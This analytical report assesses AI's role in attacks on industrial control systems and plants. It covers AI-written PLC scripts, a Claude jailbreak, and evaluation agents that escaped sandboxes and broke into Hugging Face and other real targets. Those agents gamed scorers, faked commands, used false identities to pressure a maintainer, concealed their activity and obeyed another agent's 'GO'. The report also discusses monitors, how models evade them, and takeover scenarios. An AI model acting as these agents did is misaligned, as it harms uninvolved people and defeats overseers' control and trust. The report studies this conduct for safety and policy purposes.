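On 19 August 2026, the US government reported a more direct use of AI against industrial equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency and four other agencies (AA26-231A), describes attackers who use AI to write scripts for breaking into PLCs.

The agencies say they have seen these attackers searching the internet for poorly protected controllers. The scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, can read and change a controller's memory. The most targeted industries include energy, water, food and chemicals. The targeted controller models include safety controllers, but the agencies don't report that anyone has tampered with one.

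The agencies infer that the attackers are "likely" studying sites and practising so that they can disrupt the sites later. They also say that some attackers have written data to controllers, "potentially" as a test or as preparation.

The agencies call this "an active threat" and "not a theoretical risk", but they don't confirm any physical effects. They mention safety incidents and broken equipment only as things that unauthorised access could cause.

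The agencies also say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time these scripts require. This is plausible, since AI models are good at writing short programs from public documentation. But the agencies give no measurements and don't explain how they know that an AI wrote the scripts. They may be protecting their sources. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which hadn't responded by publication. The scripts also used an existing free software library to communicate with the controllers, so some of the specialised work had been done before any AI was involved.

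A controller on the open internet lets an attacker skip the office network and begin at the second stage. Reading the controller's memory may help with the third stage, but only a little. The memory might contain the number 40, for example, with nothing to show whether that is a temperature, a pressure or how full a tank is. To find out, an attacker would need the plant's drawings or a long time to watch the numbers change. None of the activity in the advisory clearly reached the fourth stage, causing a dangerous physical state.

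Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that this activity is the first half of an attack and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". That may be true if the attacker only wants to stop a pump, but it was not true of Stuxnet or Triton, whose makers spent years on a single plant.

### Whether AI was behind the American water attacks

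The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 went further than any of these cases. They reduced water pressure and caused some flooding, and CISA says some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period. Rob Lee of Dragos told NPR he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once.

The FBI warns that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The attacks therefore reached a mild form of the fourth stage, since the water could have become unsafe to drink. There was no evidence of a shortage or unsafe water in Minnesota in the days after the first large wave hit there, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026).

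There is little evidence that AI played a part. The most direct evidence is Dragos's view that one simple piece of malware used against a water utility was probably written with AI's help. Most of the rest is inferred by linking the July water attacks to the August advisory, which came out about three weeks later and covers some of the same types of equipment. The advisory names no culprit and doesn't mention those attacks.

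Journalists have linked the AI-written scripts to the water attacks more firmly than the agencies did. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) calls the activity "likely linked" to the water attacks, although it is unclear whether this means the scripts or an earlier Iranian campaign. Sabin's (2026) Axios article about AI "supercharging" hacks of utilities mentions the scripts right after the water attacks. But the experts Sabin interviewed said that AI was saving attackers time and expertise without fundamentally changing how they break in. By October, the news site CyberScoop was introducing an opinion piece, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, by saying that "advanced AI tools" were exploiting these systems' weaknesses.

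The attackers didn't need AI to get in. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the targets in Minnesota were "very low-hanging fruit", small utilities with default passwords on controllers that anyone could reach. The security company LevelBlue (2026) concludes that legitimate engineering tools and public technical knowledge can be enough to disrupt a utility. Hackers linked to Iran had used much the same approach in late 2023, when AI models were far weaker.

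The first campaign involved at least 75 devices, and the second involved thousands by Dragos's latest count. AI might explain some of the increase, but so might the war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and gave Iranian hackers a much stronger motive.

Shared suppliers are another possible reason. The FBI noticed that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked against one may have worked against others. The locations of the attacks fit this explanation. According to Small Wars Journal, CSIS counted 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, compared with three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. If AI had given the attackers a general ability to break into waterworks, the attacks would probably have spread more evenly across the country. The clustering could also mean that Minnesota was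 better at detecting and reporting attacks.

AI probably saved some of these attackers some work, but there is no good evidence that the attacks would have failed, or been much smaller, without it.

### How reliable the reports are

The comparison of cases below divides an attack into four stages: (1) reaching the office network, (2) crossing into operational technology (OT), (3) understanding the process and (4) causing a dangerous physical state.

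| Case | Evidence that the attackers used AI | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign reported in November 2025 | Anthropic's account of how people used its own model | Stage 1, at a few of about 30 targets |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | The attacker's conversations with Claude and hundreds of files | Stage 1, then a failed attempt at stage 2 |
| Scripts in the August 2026 advisory | A statement by US agencies, which don't explain how they know | Stage 2, and perhaps part of stage 3 |
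| American water attacks, July 2026 | Dragos's view of one program, and a possible link to the advisory | Stage 4, in a mild form |

Of these four attacks, the ones that went furthest have the weakest evidence of AI use. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but it would be easy to combine the use of AI in Monterrey with the physical effects in Minnesota and describe an attack that nobody has observed.

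Recovered conversations are the best of these kinds of evidence because they show what the attacker asked for and what the model did in response. But they may contain plans that nobody carried out, or successes that the model made up. *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies*, a commentary by the security firm CovertSwarm, criticises Gambit for blurring the difference between plans that Claude generated and attacks that took place.

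The files also give only the attacker's side. Dragos's conclusion that nobody reached the Monterrey controls seems to rest on these files, and the utility didn't comment when reporters first asked. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breaches of their systems, according to SC Media, though an institution that had lost people's data would have a reason to deny it. Gambit counted nine government bodies among the victims, while Dragos counted 11 and the utility. Gambit's figure of 195 million taxpayer records can't be the number of people affected, because Mexico's population is about 130 million.

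The style of the attackers' code is weaker evidence that they used AI. Unit 42 describes later intrusions in Latin America, some at water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It inferred the use of AI partly from series of numbered scripts, each fixing the one before, and from file names containing words such as "careful" and "creative". At a Brazilian target, the attackers tried nine versions of a tool in two hours. That looks like AI, but people in a hurry also number their files and fix their mistakes. Unit 42 had better evidence in the Mexican case, where the attackers ran a chat program for AI models on one of their own servers.

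Finding AI-written code in an attack will probably become less useful for judging whether the attacker could have managed without AI, because programmers of all kinds now use AI to write code.

The companies that publish these reports usually benefit from alarm. Gambit released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos concluded from the Monterrey case that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks, and it sells a product that does this. But Dragos also said that public discussion had amplified fear and hype about autonomous AI attacks, a claim that is more believable because it doesn't help the company sell anything.

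Anthropic has mixed incentives when it reports that criminals have used Claude. Such reports are embarrassing, but they also advertise how capable the model is and how closely the company watches for misuse. Outsiders can't easily check them, because only Anthropic can see all the conversations.

A more basic problem is that the public mostly hears about careless attackers. Gambit found the Monterrey files because the attacker had left them exposed, and the attackers in Unit 42's report made the same mistake. Suppose careless and careful attackers are equally common, and that careless ones expose their files in 1 of 10 campaigns and careful ones in 1 of 1,000. About 99 percent of the recovered files would then come from careless attackers. Even a large collection of such cases would reveal very little about a state team preparing to sabotage a chemical plant.

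AI companies can correct some of this bias because they can see customers who stay hidden from everyone else, but they can't see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers.

Published cases may make AI use look more common among attackers than it is, because security companies have more reason to publicise an attack that used AI than a similar one that didn't. The best attackers probably also do more with AI than the published cases show.

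Such cases also become public only after a delay. The Monterrey intrusion came to light within about two months, largely because the attacker was careless. The Triton attackers had been inside the Saudi company's network for about three years before anyone identified their program. If a careful team used one of the much stronger models of late 2026 to get into a plant's controls, the public might not hear about it for years.

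## AI agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned

In the intrusions described so far, a person picked the victim and an AI did some of the work. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had attacked real people or organisations nobody had told them to attack. None of the known victims ran an industrial plant, but because the agents chose these targets themselves, the incidents are the closest thing to evidence about a misaligned AI attacking one.

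### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

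Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had first thought that they wanted the answers to the test. The agents already knew how to cheat on every task, but they worried that the scorer would reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't actually make the check they were worried about.

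OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet during training, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own model on 20 July, after a security alert about its own systems. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

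The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into four accounts on other services. This harmed outsiders, but nobody has reported any physical effect.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of data on another machine. The instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

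The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its target, a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site where programmers share code. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the site removed it about an hour later. The model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into the systems of a security company it had not previously encountered. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was in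 2026.

A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real and unrelated to the test. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything.

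### The AISI incident

In late July AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

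Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one long effort and left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

That agent tried to get malicious code into real open-source software, which volunteers maintain in public. It researched the people in charge, invented several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people.

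AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports another case, in which a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation found its models attacking outsiders, sometimes successfully.

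### Loss of control or permissive tests

Some researchers see a warning that developers are losing control of their models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) made this case for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, three months before the disclosures. It drew on Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which reported that earlier versions of the model had searched for credentials and given themselves extra permissions. When someone asked the model to end one computing job, it ended others too. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that control can fail in this way without strong evidence that a model has hidden goals, and they consider the search for credentials especially relevant to critical infrastructure. The July incidents fit their description well.

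Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, goes much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Speaking personally, Cotra thinks the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In such a takeover, agents would first keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, then gradually gain control of the models it builds next, and seize power once governments and armed forces depended on those models. This wouldn't involve sabotaging plants, so if Cotra is right, the attack is a serious warning about AI but not about chemical works in particular.

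The other reading is that the testers got roughly the behavior they had set up. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* takes a similar view of the AISI case. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

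Good evidence supports this reading. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

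A hundredfold reduction would still leave some incidents. If, for illustration, it applied to AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, the rate would fall to about 1 in 1,200, and a company that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks daily would have about eight incidents a day. The true rate for ordinary work is presumably far lower, since most of that work is nothing like a nearly impossible hacking test, but nobody has measured it.

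The permissive tests also don't explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged while staff were using the model internally, after an initial review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, points out that several companies have the same problem despite having "multibillion-dollar incentives" to fix it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

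The choice between these readings matters less for a plant than it might seem, because the plant's owner could easily create the same permissive set-up by accident. An agent there would have a hard goal, wide access to real machines and nobody watching it.

### What the agents did not do

Together, the incidents are strong evidence that an AI agent can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal that people gave it. The agents were trying to pass a test and attacked whoever seemed useful for that, so the incidents are not evidence that an agent aims to kill anyone.

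None of these agents looked for industrial targets either. Machine's *System shocks* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also filled an obscure German wiki with messages to each other. It contrasted this with two recent attacks on Germany's power supply, which people had carried out with fairly primitive methods.

The agents also did not keep up a plan for months, let alone for years as the Triton attackers did. Unauthorised messaging recurred from May to July, but the board they used in the Hugging Face attack was active for less than a week in the period the investigators studied.

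Some agents did stop working on their assigned tasks. They began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". Some ended their own runs early, risking failure, to gather information for the others. So a group of agents can drift away from what anybody asked for within days. This group moved towards more elaborate cheating, but the same process could presumably lead to other behaviour that nobody asked for.

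### How such behaviour could reach a plant by accident

The most direct way for an agent to end up attacking a real plant is probably the mistake that Opus 4.7 made. Researchers have good reason to build tests around fictional waterworks and chemical plants. If a fictional plant shared its name with a real one, and somebody left the test connected to the internet, an agent could attack the real plant's controls while treating them as part of the exercise.

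This would be an accident, since the agent wouldn't foresee any damage, but it could look much like a deliberate attack. An agent that merely enters a control system by mistake leaves the safeguards alone. But if the exercise were to defeat the safety system, the agent would try to do so, and the plant's calculation for accidents would no longer apply.

An agent could also reach a plant by searching widely. If, to use an invented figure, 1 in every 10,000 systems were an industrial controller, an agent that scanned 9,000 systems at random would have about a 59 percent chance of hitting at least one. The recent attacks on American water systems showed that many controllers can be reached. The agent would then need a reason to send commands. An agent looking for a hidden file has little reason to open a valve, and would be more likely to read what it could and move on.

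Reading alone can cause trouble, however. On 4 July the agents used one of OpenAI's internal services so constantly that it failed, although they relied on it and had nothing to gain from breaking it. Assante and Lee warn that exploring a control network can also make industrial hardware fail.

Even then, the most likely result is a plant shutdown. An agent that wasn't trying to kill anyone would be very unlikely to cause dozens of deaths.

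### What a deliberate attack would need

A deliberate attack would depend much less on luck, but the agents would need several things they lacked in July. They would need a goal that mass deaths would serve, and none of the incidents shows any sign of one. They would have to choose a suitable plant and learn how its process could fail, which human attackers have rarely managed. They would also have to stay hidden while they did this, perhaps for months.

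The agents did show some of the necessary skills. They divided up the work, some looking for flaws and others for credentials, and they rebuilt the message board within days of losing it. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples came from obvious tests, where the faking was meant to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that agents seemed only rarely motivated to deceive people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden their activity from investigators if they had tried. The AISI agent did try to deceive a person, but failed.

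The agents would have had serious weaknesses as saboteurs. They interfered with each other, and they caused an outage on 4 July that led OpenAI to open a security incident the next day. At a plant, either problem might have alerted the operators.

Some agents also refused to take part. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive action to stop the others from transferring private data. A conspiracy in which some members sabotage the rest is hard to keep secret. It would be unwise to depend on this, though. The objectors didn't prevent the attack, and while more agents might object to a plan to kill people, hardly any might object if they thought it was a simulation.

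### AI agents installed in plants

An agent that a plant's owner has installed doesn't need to break in, but few such agents have real authority so far. IEEE Computer Society describes the move to autonomous control as slow and says most industrial deployments are still at an early stage. S&P Global's *Next in Tech* (2026), a podcast with a guest from the automation company ABB, also notes caution, because mistakes in physical systems carry much greater risks.

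Laboratories and some manufacturers are moving faster. In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate devices such as microscopes, lasers and robot arms. With the standard, connecting a device takes hours or minutes instead of weeks, and a file lists what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent built a controller that restores a laser to the right frequency 99.3 percent of the time without human help.

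That is impressive for a laser, where a failure means calling an engineer. A plant could accept a similar rate, 7 failures in 1,000, only if other safeguards dealt with the failures. The relief device in the earlier example of the pressurised tank is about as reliable, and it is just one of several layers of protection.

Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning has limits and still requires expert oversight. When protein samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs until researchers corrected it. This did no harm, but an agent that made a similar mistake at a plant might ignore a real rise in pressure because it took it for a faulty reading. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) also raises questions about what permissions such agents should have and who monitors them.

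Agents that defend a plant's network could make a related mistake by treating an unfamiliar event as an attack. According to Pogorelec, the research agent that decides whether to reboot a live process learned from 14 days of network traffic. That period may not include a planned outage, a change of product or a storm.

At least one report describes AI-assisted work destroying industrial equipment, though the AI wasn't running a plant. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to help adapt an attack from one type of programmable logic controller (PLC) to another, and accidentally ruined some of the hardware. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, notes that water utilities use such controllers. Claude still needed a lot of human guidance, according to the OECD's summary, *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial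 Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). Losing a controller on a test bench is minor, but it shows that such experiments can damage equipment by accident. There seems to be no public report of an installed AI agent injuring anyone at a plant.

The Hugging Face attack suggests two ways that could change. One is that a manager could give an agent a production target the plant can't safely reach. The agent would then be in much the same position as one given an unsolvable test question, and the agents in July very rarely gave up. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when they find a task is impossible. But stopping halfway through a reaction may itself be dangerous, so engineers would have to decide in advance what a safe stop is.

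An agent can also mistake another agent's message for authorisation. One agent paused during the attack because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" No human had authorised anything. Suppose a plant had one agent for maintenance and another for running the process, and the maintenance agent asked the other to bypass an alarm for a few hours. If the second agent treated the request as an order, the plant would lose a safeguard without any person's agreement.

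## Limits on access to AI models, and security rules for plants

The plant's owner could prevent that loss by giving neither agent the power to bypass an alarm. The company that makes the model could also train it to check who authorised a request, or have a monitor stop it. Barriers like these exist both around AI models and in plants, and most of them help more with some of the three scenarios than with others:

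| Barrier | Misuse | Accident | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Helps, unless attackers use an open-weight model | Little help | Some help, if the training also affects what the model does unasked |
| Monitoring how people and agents use a model | Helps, with the same exception | Can stop an agent partway | Helps, unless the AI evades the monitor |
| Restricting who can use a model | Gives defenders a few months | Little help | Little help, because the developer still runs the model |
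| Separating a plant's networks | Helps | Helps against agents outside the plant | Helps against agents outside the plant |
| Running the plant by hand | Helps if staff notice in time | Helps if staff notice in time | Helps if staff notice in time |
| Storing less of a dangerous chemical | Limits the deaths | Limits the deaths | Limits the deaths |

### Refusals and monitoring

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round this training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts at one request would have about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra.

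But sabotaging a plant would take many answers. Someone who needed 20 would have to make about 235 attempts with Astra, compared with 49 with the older model, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast program picks out conversations about hacking, and a slower model then reads them and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the account. The company lists the disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure as one of three kinds of catastrophe it considers when designing these safeguards.

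Four outside companies tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a method that OpenAI counted as serious. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it has addressed. It also concedes that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreak that works on many requests. These are decent tests, but there seem to be no public figures on how often the safeguards fail against real attackers. One real attacker, in the Monterrey case, got past many of Claude's refusals.

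Industrial sabotage may be especially hard for a monitor to recognise, because honest engineers also ask what happens to a process when a valve closes, and an attacker can spread such questions over several accounts. Monitors are probably better at catching attempts to break into a plant's computer systems than the engineering questions that come later. That is still useful, because most attackers have to break in first.

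### When the model itself is the danger

Refusing harmful requests does little to prevent attacks that a model starts without being asked. OpenAI therefore tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems when given nearly impossible hacking tasks, as its agents did in July. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. A week after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning that passing every such test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. One reason is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

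OpenAI also has a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause an agent. The monitor doesn't approve each step first, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. A pause may come soon enough to stop an agent that is slowly working its way into a network, but an agent already running a plant could open a valve in less than a second. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to.

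*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary US guidance that followed the summer's incidents. It recommends that developers isolate their tests better, decide in advance when to shut a model down, bring in outside auditors and avoid relying only on AI to monitor other AI. The last recommendation matters because METR's president had told Congress that leading companies do almost exactly what it warns against.

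### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The big AI companies have promised to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that each of the forum's members has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs more scrutiny or protection.

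A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and work out how to exploit them, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and it released the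 model two days later.

In the hardest tests, Astra broke out of a web browser after 29 hours, though that copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. It broke out of the official version after another 12 hours. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's experts supervised but gave no hints. In tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but none in the hardest group.

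The threshold delayed Astra and changed the terms of its release, but the launch came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's leaders decided, on the advice of an internal group, that the safeguards were sufficient.

Ordinary customers don't get all of Astra's hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 percent of tasks that required writing a working demonstration of an attack, while the version for approved defenders completed 92 percent. An approved account is therefore well worth stealing. If each of the 2,000 organisations in the programme had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an account to hackers in a year, there would be about an 86 percent chance of at least one theft that year. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security for this reason, and it still monitors what they do.

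The Critical threshold is a poor guide to how much danger a model poses to plants. The July attacks on American water systems took far less skill than breaking out of a well-protected browser, so a model could help someone attack a badly run waterworks long before it reached the threshold. Even after reaching it, a model might not know how to cause a toxic release at a well-run chemical plant.

### Other thresholds, and the law

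Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets capability levels for cyberattacks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says testing focuses on how much a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. For plants, this seems more useful to test than whether a model can act alone, because a model that halves the cost of an attack matters even if people still do part of the work. But a test that measures only the cost of hacking would miss the cost of gathering intelligence on the target, which was probably the largest cost of Stuxnet. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning, but not the critical level.

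Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". The version in force in 2025 listed cyberattacks as something to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but without a threshold it is harder for outsiders to tell when a company ought to impose such restrictions. Companies can also change their own rules, and Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026.

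Laws are harder to change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people. Half of the industrial accidents on Beck's list killed 33 people or fewer, so a typical plant disaster would not reach either threshold on deaths alone, although it could if serious injuries were counted too.

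SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't forbid them from releasing a model that has reached a given capability. It also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a person directed a model throughout an attack on a plant, as the Monterrey attacker directed Claude, the attack might not count, however many people died.

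### Open-weight models

All these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once its files are public, users can remove its refusals and run it where nobody can monitor them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

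The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Refusals hardly slowed the testers. Another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps. They could fall further behind, or catch up faster by copying stronger models. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned the US Congress that distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one, transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole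 runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members mostly sell closed models and have a commercial reason to worry about copies. But AISI agrees that most safeguards don't survive once a model's files are public.

Open-weight models also have advantages for plants. An owner can run one without sending data outside, and no supplier can change or withdraw it, which matters for equipment that has to work for years. A ban would deprive defenders of these benefits and would be hard to enforce abroad.

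Restricting access to a model therefore mainly gives defenders a head start. Its value depends on what they can change in a few months.

### Separate networks and manual operation

Taking controllers off the internet is probably the most useful quick change. After the July attacks, CISA advised water utilities to do this, to put remote access behind a protected gateway and to improve their passwords. This advice addresses the way the attackers got in. Following it would also protect a plant almost completely from an AI agent scanning the internet at random, since the agent couldn't reach the controllers.

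Separation works less well against a patient attacker. The makers of Stuxnet, the Triton attackers and the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory all got through to the controls. Separation also doesn't protect against an AI agent that the owner has installed inside the plant.

If an attacker gets through, staff may be able to take over by hand, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015 and in a small Minnesota town in July 2026. These cases are good evidence that manual operation shortens an outage, but weaker evidence that it would prevent a toxic release. To prevent one, staff would first have to notice the danger, perhaps while their screens showed normal readings, and enough trained people would have to be on site.

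Small utilities often lack such people. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, many of them tiny. An operator who looks after several sites may have put a controller online to avoid driving to it at night. Meserole points out that skilled attackers may have thought targets like these weren't worth the effort, but that this will probably change as AI automates more of the work.

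Small water systems also face fewer legal requirements. Federal rules require a system to assess its risks, including cyberattacks, only if it serves more than 3,300 people, so the Minnesota town, with about 1,700, would be exempt. In 2023 EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Several states and water industry groups sued, arguing that EPA had exceeded its authority, and the agency withdrew the requirement in October of that year.

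### The lapse of chemical security rules

For sixteen years the United States had security rules for its most dangerous chemical sites, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, says that CISA had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk by 2023. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including one on cybersecurity, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. CFATS didn't cover public water systems.

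Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The programme expired on 28 July 2023, and the owners of these sites have since decided for themselves how much security they need. 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation, reports that industry groups want the programme back and that a member of Congress has tried to revive it through the annual defence bill.

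It is hard to say how much protection was lost, because CISA hasn't assessed the effects and GAO couldn't analyse the old inspection records, which CISA no longer keeps in a usable form. In 2020, GAO found that the programme's cybersecurity guidance was more than ten years out of date. CFATS may therefore have been much better at keeping intruders off the grounds than at stopping hackers from reaching the controllers.

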